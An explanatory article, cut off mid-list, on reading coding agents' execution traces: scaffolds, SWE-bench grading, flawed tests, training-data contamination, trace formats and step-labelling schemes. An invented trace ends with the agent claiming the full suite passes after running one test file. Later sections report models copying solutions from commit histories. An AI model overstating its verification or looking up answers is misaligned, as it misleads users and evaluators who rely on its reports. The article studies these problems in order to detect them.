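# Analysing the execution traces of software-engineering agents: decision paths, bug localisation and what pass rates leave out

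## Coding agents, their traces and the tests that grade them

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading, editing and executing code. It starts from a bug report and a copy of a project's code, searches the files, runs commands, changes some lines and tests the result. It then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Every run leaves a trace, which many papers call a trajectory, that records what the model wrote, what it did and what the tools returned. Developers usually judge coding agents by their pass rate, the share of tasks on which the submitted patch passes a benchmark's tests. The pass rate depends only on the patch, so finding out how an agent arrived at a repair, or why it failed to, requires reading the trace.

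### The model and the scaffold

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it needs other software to open files and run tests. This software is called the scaffold, or in some papers the harness or framework. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes it as the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the tools, and the management of the model's context (the text it can read at one time).

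The scaffold sends the model the instructions, the bug report and the history of the run so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a request, for instance to search the project for a function name. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits a patch or the run hits a limit on steps, time or text. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the scaffold is part of the problem-solver because it determines what the model reads, which tools it has and whether the run may continue.

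Some scaffolds leave many more decisions to the model than others. SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) supplies purpose-built commands: a search that returns at most 50 results, a viewer that displays at most 100 lines of a file, and an editor that discards an edit if an automatic check finds certain errors in it. With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of a 300-task benchmark, against 11% with an ordinary Linux command line. mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative, offers only the command line. Agentless, which *SWE-MILE* (2026) contrasts with both, replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of localisation (finding the code that must change), repair and validation. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) calls agents of the Agentless kind workflow-based and agents of the SWE-agent kind open-process.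 When a run locates the fault before editing anything, that order was the model's choice if the agent is SWE-agent, but the designers' if it is Agentless.

The scaffold's contribution to an agent's success is less clear than it once looked. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% under mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% under SWE-agent with extra tools, although the settings behind such figures do not always match. Liu and Han ran seven newer models in three widely used scaffolds, then reran the same pairings with nothing changed. On their 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they swapped the scaffold and when they simply reran the same pairing. There were exceptions, such as the OpenCode scaffold, which trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The amount of text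 processed per solved task can vary far more than the success rate, and Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found up to a fortyfold difference between scaffolds. A trace is thus evidence about a model and a scaffold together, and it is one of many runs the pair might have produced on the same bug.

### What one step contains

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define a trace formally as a sequence of triples:

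T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here tᵢ is the thought, the reasoning that the model writes in ordinary language. The action aᵢ is a call to something outside the model, such as an edit or a test run, and rᵢ is the result, such as an error message. Each triple is one step, and n is the number of steps in the trace. Liu and Han count each call to the model as a step. This usually gives the same count, but not always, because a model can request several actions in one reply. Step counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers count the same unit.

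An invented example makes this concrete. A small Python library has a function that turns sizes such as "2K" into a number of bytes:

```python
FACTORS = {"K": 1024, "M": 1024**2}

def parse_size(text):
    for unit, value in FACTORS.items():
        if text.endswith(unit):
            factor = value
    return int(text.rstrip("KM")) * factor
```

A user reports that `parse_size("512")` crashes. The agent's trace might run like this:

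| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find where this function is defined. | Search the project for `parse_size` | Definition in `units.py`, one call in `cli.py` |
| 2 | The definition is in `units.py`. | Open `units.py` | The code above |
| 3 | `factor` gets a value only when a unit matches. I'll confirm that this causes the crash. | Run a short script that calls `parse_size("512")` | `UnboundLocalError` for the variable `factor` |
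| 4 | A number without a unit should mean bytes, so `factor` should start at 1. | Insert `factor = 1` above the loop | File saved |
| 5 | The script should work now. | Run the script again | `512` |
| 6 | I should check that nothing else broke. | Run `tests/test_units.py` | 14 tests passed |

The agent then submits its one-line patch with the message "Fixed. The full test suite passes." It found the fault in steps 1 and 2, reproduced the bug in step 3, repaired it in step 4, and checked the repair in steps 5 and 6. Real traces are longer and much less tidy, and researchers have devised several schemes for labelling their steps.

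A saved trace can also hold more than the model had in its context at a given step. Long runs fill the context, so many scaffolds shorten old results before they call the model again. SWE-agent collapses every result older than the last five into a single line. In one run that Lewis reproduces, on a bug in the web framework Django, a tool returned 26,684 characters, but the scaffold later sent the model only 512 of them and kept the rest on disk. An analyst who finds a clue in an early result therefore cannot assume that it was still in the model's context forty steps later. Checking this requires a record of what the scaffold sent at each call.

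### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

Most studies of coding agents take their bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss code. Users can open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, and developers can answer with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.

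Next, they filtered the candidates by running the tests. For each candidate, they added only the new tests from the pull request and recorded which failed, then applied the rest of the change and ran the tests again. They kept a candidate if at least one test went from failing to passing and installation and execution produced no errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. On average, an issue is 195 words long and a project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding test files. The developers' own repair, which serves as the reference patch (or gold patch), changes an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files. Finding so few lines in so much code is a large part of the job.

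Grading uses two groups of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains under the names that have since become standard. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the buggy code and pass once the developers' repair is in place, so they check whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and they check that the patch has not damaged anything else. If the invented bug were a SWE-bench task, its fail-to-pass test might assert that `parse_size("512")` equals 512, and the 14 tests from step 6 would be pass-to-pass tests. The grader applies the agent's patch to a copy of the project and runs both groups. Writing F for the first group and P for the second, the rule is:

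a patch resolves the task if and only if every test in F and every test in P passes.

The pass rate, also called the resolution rate, is the number of resolved tasks divided by the number attempted, with no partial credit. In Lewis's example, a patch makes seven of ten fail-to-pass tests succeed, giving a fail-to-pass fraction of 0.70, but the task still counts as a failure. The amount of testing also varies by task. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, while a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works.

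In the first results, from the 2023 paper, Claude 2 did best but resolved only 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch in one reply, without any loop.

Some tasks were also close to impossible because the issue left out something that the tests required. OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for two possible faults: an issue that was too vague, and fail-to-pass tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task that scored 2 or more for either fault, along with tasks that had other major problems. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict, but wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

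The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks published in August 2024. One task that the reviewers approved looks much like the invented bug. A function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it uses a variable before giving it a value, and the fail-to-pass test checks exactly that input. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, against 16% on the original benchmark. The reviewers also estimated how long each repair would take a developer, from under 15 minutes (196 tasks) to over an hour (45), so an analyst can compare runs on bugs of similar difficulty. The set still had faults, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, explaining why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

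### Trace studies and the agents of late 2026

People who built agents first kept traces for debugging and for training models on past runs. For debugging, Yang and colleagues read runs by hand to see where the model struggled with its tools. Systematic study began in June 2025, when Ceka and colleagues compared the traces of five agents on SWE-bench Verified, and Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 120 traces from three agents step by step. Bouzenia and Pradel had found no established method for studying such logs.

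The agents in those two studies were far weaker than today's. The three agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied succeeded on roughly 27% of their tasks. The best of the five that Ceka and colleagues studied, OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved nine of the 45 Verified tasks that reviewers had estimated would take over an hour. In Liu and Han's 2026 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the same 45 tasks and 422 of 447 easier ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra on 642 tasks from a newer benchmark its makers designed to be harder.

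Agents do less well on work outside the benchmarks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Because success rates are changing this quickly, findings from 2025 about how often agents fail, or at what stage, describe the agents of that year, though the methods for reading traces have dated less.

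For the size-parsing bug, the grader returns only "pass". It would return the same result for an agent that guessed the missing line without running anything, or one that downloaded the developers' fix from GitHub. The trace distinguishes these cases. An analyst can see whether the agent read the faulty function before editing it, whether it ever reproduced the crash, and whether a test result changed what it did next. When a patch fails, the trace may show that the agent never opened the right file, or that it wrote a sound fix at step 20 and undid it at step 30. An analyst can also check the agent's account of its work against the trace. In the invented run, the agent said in its closing message that the full test suite passes, but step 6 had run only one test file.

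## Deciding when a pass rate is not enough

Reading traces is slow and not always the right response to a doubtful pass rate. A benchmark's tests can reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one, and the solution may have been in the model's training data. Better tests or new tasks can fix some of these problems before anyone reads a trace.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's reviewers tried to screen out unfair tests when they built SWE-bench Verified in 2024. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced engineers review each one independently. Another team checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4%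 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was what OpenAI called narrow tests, which enforce details of the developers' own fix. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the goal was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs. Another 18.8% of the tasks had wide tests, which check for behaviour not described in the issue. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in the same function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

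The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, and broken tasks are bound to be common among those. That is about 82 broken tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more. The 16% is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks that also come from the history of real projects. Five months later, in July 2026, it withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in two stages. First, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two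 separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks:

- AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, several times over, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, and formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

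OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag received no second review, so any faults it missed would raise the figure.

Some of these faults make a task easier. OpenAI found not only strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, but also tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers reported this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents reported it in 4.1%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones.

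Datacurve, which was launching a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had already examined SWE-Bench Pro in May 2026. According to Noqta, it ran ten model configurations on 30 of the tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch did what the task asked. By that measure, the benchmark had misgraded about a third of the 789 runs. The result depends on how reliable the judge was, but it is consistent with OpenAI's audit.

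### Tests that accept wrong patches

Suppose the agent in the invented size-parsing example had put `factor = 1` one line lower, inside the loop. `parse_size("512")` would return 512, as the fail-to-pass test requires. But `parse_size("2K")` would return 2, because the loop sets the factor to 1,024 when it reaches K and then back to 1 when it reaches M. The patch would still pass unless one of the existing tests used K.

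Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often wrong patches pass the benchmark. They ran each project's full test suite on the 877 passing patches that three agents had produced on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can break code elsewhere and still pass. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed.

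Wang and colleagues then looked for wrong patches that even the full set of tests accepts. Their tool, PatchDiff, identifies functions that a patch affects and prompts a language model to write a test that passes with either the agent's patch or the developers' patch, but not both. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to remove unreliable ones. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the patches.

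In one of these cases, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, while the developers fixed the check itself. PatchDiff's test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the developers' version rejected it.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be correct, because an issue often doesn't specify the right behaviour for every case. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51. From this they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' pass rates by around six percentage points.

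In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used tougher tests and rejected a higher share of passing patches. They had a language model write tests for the code around the reference patch, targeting lines that no test had executed. The model also wrote faulty variants of the reference patch that still passed the benchmark, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

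Some of those 2,184 patches are wrong only by a demanding standard. One task is to change how Django passes a database password to the PostgreSQL client. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test uses only a text password, while the new test tries other kinds, which 25 patches cannot handle. But the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention other kinds of password, so OpenAI's reviewers might well have called the new test too wide. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues loosen tests that fit only the reference patch and have three language models vote on whether each faulty variant is really faulty. Still, tightening a benchmark's tests risks rejecting more correct patches, and the true share of wrong patches depends partly on how much an agent should infer from a short bug report.

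### What maintainers make of passing patches

A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it does everything the issue asks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

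Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 of the developers' original patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate on average. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark.

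Better tests would have caught some of the problems the maintainers objected to, such as patches that left the bug in place or broke other code. Other common reasons for rejection were verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions, which better tests would not have caught. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise a patch after review. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the code quality problems. All five models are now more than a year old.

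In a small check for the opposite error, the study's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the benchmark's tests and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 tasks. Strict tests therefore seem to have lowered these models' scores only slightly on these three projects. OpenAI's audit found far more problems because it concentrated on tasks that a strong model kept failing. As agents improve, broken tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

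### Solutions in the training data

The repairs for SWE-bench's bugs are public, and many companies train their models on public code, so the repairs may be in a model's training data. This problem is usually called contamination. OpenAI first saw signs of it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are versions of Django.

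OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised solutions. For each task, GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit details from each model and could change its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the solution itself. All three models reproduced reference patches or details of task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of a Django task, produced the patch with the correct line numbers.

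The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how many points this added to their scores, because a model that can reproduce a patch when coaxed may not draw on it in an ordinary run. OpenAI reports evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but gives no figure. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may have had a commercial interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. However, OpenAI's examples of contamination include its own model.

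Tasks that postdate a model's training data give a more direct test of memorisation. An article in Communications of the ACM notes that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, which consists of such tasks. Memorisation of older tasks could explain the gap, although the newer tasks may also be harder. Even if a model has memorised nothing, its training can make its score a poorer guide to its performance on other tasks. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* compared models, some of them trained further on SWE-bench traces, on a purpose-built set of Django tasks and found that benchmark rankings often did not carry over.

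### Current benchmarks and the audit-trail proposal

Several benchmarks have taken over the role of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks, and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1 (InfoQ, 2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, publishes a Coding Agent Index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories.

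FrontierCode, made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, is the most direct attempt to test for what maintainers want. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. A patch passes only if it meets every requirement the maintainer considers essential. These can include limits on which files it changes, and any tests the agent writes must fail on the original code. A language model grades style. To avoid rejecting correct solutions, another tool adapts the tests to the names and error messages the agent chose.

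In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate, which measures how often it accepts wrong solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but this figure comes from the company's own analysis. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version also gives a run a score of zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution. Applying that rule requires a record of the run as well as the patch.

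Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard should appear without an audit trail. The trail would document the benchmark rather than individual runs. It would state:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
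- what the makers did to limit leakage into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. For instance, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about what the test contains.

OpenAI's audits do not meet the standard either. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for each task, so nobody else can exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score. One drawback of the proposal is that future models could also memorise a public list of unstated requirements. Publishing only the identifiers of the broken tasks would avoid most of that risk and still allow the recalculation.

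### The case for outcome scores

Developers still rely on pass rates for good reasons. Once a benchmark exists, grading another agent takes little more than computing time, and every agent faces the same tests. Tests also don't measure how an agent works, so one that works in a strange order gets full credit if its patch passes, whereas someone reading its trace might mark it down for not debugging as a person would.

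Outcome scores can also answer practical questions directly. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model the same score as Claude Fable 5 on its coding index, at less than half the cost per task, which may be almost all a company needs to know to choose between them. Combining several benchmarks also makes a comparison less dependent on the faults of any one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, uses a combined index from Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra leads that index overall but scores 164 for software engineering, against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. Even METR, which found a large gap between tests and maintainers, does not argue against using benchmarks to compare models.

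Faulty tests distort comparisons less than they distort the scores themselves, as long as they affect all the agents about equally. The tougher tests in *SWE-ABS* cut scores by 14.6 points on average and reshuffled the top 30. But the original top five were within 2.4 points of one another, and with 500 tasks a pass rate near 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 points:

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.019

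That ranking was already fragile. Larger gaps are safer, but they can still shrink. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one agent's lead over another fell from 7.2 points to 2.2 when they excluded every patch that behaved differently from the reference.

Better tests also catch mistakes that are hard to spot in a trace. If the agent had put `factor = 1` inside the loop, its trace would look as orderly as the trace of the correct repair. The agent would still find the function, reproduce the crash, make the edit and see the script print 512. One test that calls `parse_size("2K")` would expose the error. Running all the tests that a project's developers have already written takes even less work, and it would have caught the 7.8% of patches that Wang and colleagues found in their first check.

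### Choosing between better tests and traces

Whether an analyst needs traces depends mainly on whether the question is about the patch or about the run that produced it.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the patch work in cases that the benchmark's tests leave out? | Better tests |
| Which of two agents solves more tasks? | Pass rates on audited tasks, over repeated runs |
| Would the project accept the patch? | Review by maintainers, or grading rules they helped to write |
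| How did the agent find the fault, and did it check its repair? | Traces |
| Is the agent's account of its work true? | Traces |
| Did the agent fail, or did the tests reject a correct patch? | Both |
| Did the agent work out the repair, remember it or look it up? | Both |

When an agent fails a task, the analyst should first read the failing test and ask whether a competent developer could have inferred what it requires from the issue and the surrounding code. If not, the failure is not evidence of a weakness in the agent, and searching its trace for the cause will probably turn up something irrelevant. Traces can also help to find such tasks, as they did in OpenAI's July audit. When several agents understand the bug, fix it in sensible ways and fail on the same import error, the test is the most likely cause.

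Detecting memorised solutions also requires both kinds of evidence. Comparing an agent's results on old and fresh tasks of similar difficulty can indicate how much its score depends on what its model has seen, but not which runs used a memorised answer. A trace sometimes shows this, as with `edit_only`, but a model can also reproduce a memorised repair without leaving any sign in the trace, so the absence of a sign proves little. It is easier to establish that an agent looked up the answer during a run, because the trace should contain the command that fetched it.

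The checks that take the least work should come first. Before reading any traces, an analyst can drop tasks with known faults, run each project's full test suite on the passing patches, and repeat some runs to see how often the outcome changes. In the study by Wang and colleagues, running the full test suites would have changed 68 of the 877 runs from successes to failures.

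## Recording a run and labelling its steps

Reading agents' traces in full is seldom practical. In *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand measured 3,973 traces from SWE-bench Verified and found an average of 35,664 lines and about three million characters. Researchers therefore record the traces, convert logs from different scaffolds to one format that a program can compare, and label each step with its purpose. The choice of format and labels affects every later measurement, even a simple count of how often an agent tested its patch.

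### What to record

Scaffolds shorten the history of a long run, so a complete record includes each request to the model as well as the scaffold's own log. *Roller* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs agents in eight scaffolds and can save both. Saving every request takes a lot of space because each one repeats the history so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, the requests in a 100-step run contain 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps' worth of text, about 50 times as much as the log.

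A usable record of a run contains:

- each thought, each action with its full arguments, and each output
- every edit, the final patch and the test results
- the versions of the model, the scaffold and the tools
- the settings, including limits on time and text
- the files that the agent started from
- the amount of text processed and the cost of each call to the model
- the reason the run ended.

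Among the settings, *TrajectoryDB* (2026) lists the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the random seed.

Reading the settings from the requests sent to the model is safest, because the software between the analyst and the model can change them. *Roller* tested seven scaffolds with seven models at four levels of reasoning, on a simple task of writing and reading a file. In eight of the 196 combinations, the evidence contradicted the specified level, and in another 23 the level could not be confirmed. One run specified low reasoning, but all three requests to the model specified high, and the agent still completed the task. A study of how reasoning affects behaviour would have put that run in the wrong group.

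An analyst who wants the cost of a whole task needs both the agent's transcripts and the logs of a gateway, a program that forwards requests to model providers. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) compares these two sources over 93 days of work with four coding agents, covering 51 sessions and $552 of spending. The transcripts record which model the agent appeared to be using, and they did not match the gateway logs, which record where each request actually went and what it cost. But the gateway misses much of the traffic from agents that run on a subscription.

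The recorded outputs can also show that a run was broken. *Roller* describes two benchmark runs in which all 131 searches failed because of a missing setting, yet the graders still produced scores. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, both attempts hit the output length limit and left an empty patch, which scored zero. Without the recorded reason for stopping, an analyst might conclude that the agent had looked for a repair and found none.

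### Public collections of traces

Many questions can be answered with existing traces. The makers of SWE-bench keep a public store of the traces that teams submit with their leaderboard entries. For *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção downloaded 9,374 of these traces, from 19 agents on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Almost every agent attempted every task, so an analyst can compare how different agents handled the same bug. But each agent has only one run per task, so an analyst can't measure how much an agent varies between runs on the same task.

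The 3,973 traces that Jyu and colleagues measured are on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. They come from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each run with four models. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) released 1,815 OpenHands traces from eight models, with labels and quality scores. Two other collections, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, were built for training models. SWE-Gym has roughly 6,000 traces but from only three models, and R2E-Gym has roughly 3,300 from only one.

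None of these collections covers the models of late 2026, so anyone studying a current agent will probably have to record its runs themselves. *Roller* can import the session files that Claude Code and Codex save on a developer's computer. These files show agents doing everyday work, but they lack the fixed record of starting files and settings that *Roller* makes for its own runs.

### Converting logs to one format

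Each scaffold has its own log format, so Bouzenia and Pradel wrote a separate parser for each of the three agents they studied. Two of the agents stored thoughts, actions and results in separate fields. The third, AutoCodeRover, produced loosely structured text, so its parser looked for tool names, took the text before each one as the thought and extracted the result separately. Such a parser can misplace the boundary between thought and action, which matters if the analyst later compares the two.

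A shared format reduces this work. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) comes from Harbor, a framework for running and evaluating agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* describes a text file that names the agent, its version and its model, and then lists the steps. In this format, the step in which the size-parsing agent reproduced the crash might look like this:

```json
{
  "step_id": 4,
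  "source": "agent",
  "reasoning_content": "factor gets a value only when a unit matches.",
  "message": "I'll confirm that this causes the crash.",
  "tool_calls": [{
    "tool_call_id": "call_3",
    "function_name": "bash",
    "arguments": {"command": "python reproduce.py"}
  }],
  "observation": {"results": [{
    "source_call_id": "call_3",
    "content": "UnboundLocalError: 'factor'"
  }]},
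  "metrics": {"prompt_tokens": 2100, "completion_tokens": 60}
}
```

This was step 3 in the original table, but ATIF also numbers the user's message, so the bug report becomes step 1. The identifier `call_3` links the result to the action that produced it, which is essential when a model requests several actions at once. The last line gives the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenHands logs only running totals, so Harbor's converter subtracts each total from the next to get the count for each step.

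Harbor also supplies a program that checks ATIF files, for instance that the step numbers are consecutive and that every result refers to a real call. A file can pass these checks and still leave out something the agent did.

The format has changed quickly. Harbor's page gives 1.4 as the current version, but Arize's *ATIF v1.7 Trajectory Upload* (2026) describes support for a later one that can hold the traces of sub-agents, helpers to which the main agent delegates work. An unofficial PyPI package, *atif*, implements version 1.8. The programming-language project Go (2026) uses a field list that includes the level of reasoning and a flag for copied steps. After the scaffold has summarised the history, a trace can begin with steps copied from an earlier one, and a program that doesn't check the flag will count those actions twice. In one of Go's sample files, the copied steps carry the flag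 and omit the token counts, which the earlier trace already holds.

Analysts should keep the original log after converting it. Harbor's *Loading trajectories* warns that Harbor may drop system messages, images and details specific to the original agent when it converts an ATIF trace to another agent's format. Replaying a run from a given step also requires a copy of the files the agent was working on, because neither the original log nor the ATIF file can restore them.

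*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to an alternative to ATIF called OpenTelemetry, a set of conventions that some companies already use for recording calls to models and tools. But several tools for analysing traces accept ATIF, including AgentLens, the software of Sahoo and colleagues, and Docent, from Transluce.

### Four labelling schemes

Once the traces share a format, each step needs a label. Four schemes cover most of the published work on coding agents:

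- Bouzenia and Pradel use eight action types: explore, locate, search, reproduce, generate fix, run tests, refactor and explain.
- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, use three phases: localisation, patching and validation. Anything else is "general". Their scheme is part of a method called Graphectory.
- Mehtiyev and Assunção use 13 symbols that also encode the result. There are three for locating code, four for patching, four for validation, one for setting up the environment and one for everything else.
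- Sahoo and colleagues use four intents: exploration, implementation, verification and orchestration. The last covers planning and bookkeeping.

The eight action types distinguish writing a test to reproduce a bug from reading code to find it, which the three phases do not. They also take more work to apply. Bouzenia and Pradel could label familiar tools automatically, but had to read many terminal commands individually, and 8.3% of the actions fitted no category.

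Including each action's result in its label helps distinguish runs that contain similar actions. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's scheme, `P` is a clean edit and `Ps` is an edit that causes a syntax error. On one Django task, an agent with GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors in a run of 36 actions. A list of phases would show only a long stretch of patching, but the symbols also show that most of the edits caused syntax errors.

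The name of a tool is often not enough to choose a label. Suppose the size-parsing project already has a failing test for `parse_size("512")`. An agent that runs `pytest`, Python's usual testing tool, before editing anything learns where the fault lies. After the edit, the same command checks the repair. The four schemes handle this differently:

| Action | Bouzenia and Pradel | Liu and colleagues | Mehtiyev and Assunção | Sahoo and colleagues |
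|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the source code with `grep` | Search | Localisation | Locate by search | Exploration |
| Run `pytest`; a test fails | Run tests | Localisation | Validation: test failure | Verification |
| Edit `units.py` | Generate fix | Patching | Clean patch | Implementation |
| Run `pytest`; all tests pass | Run tests | Validation | Validation: passed | Verification |
| Search the test file with `grep` | Search | Validation | Locate by search | Exploration |

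Two steps in this run count as checking under Liu and colleagues' rules, and two under Sahoo and colleagues' rules, but only one step counts under both. A figure such as "the agent spent 40% of its actions on validation" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which labelling scheme produced it. To find out whether agents test their patches, an analyst should count only the test runs that follow an edit, whichever labels the scheme uses.

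### Graphectory's labelling rules

To build their rules, Liu and colleagues first listed the commands that the agents used. Two of the researchers and GPT-5 independently decided which phases each command could serve, and the two researchers settled any disagreements. A program then applies these rules to every action in order:

1. If a command can serve only one phase, the action gets that phase.
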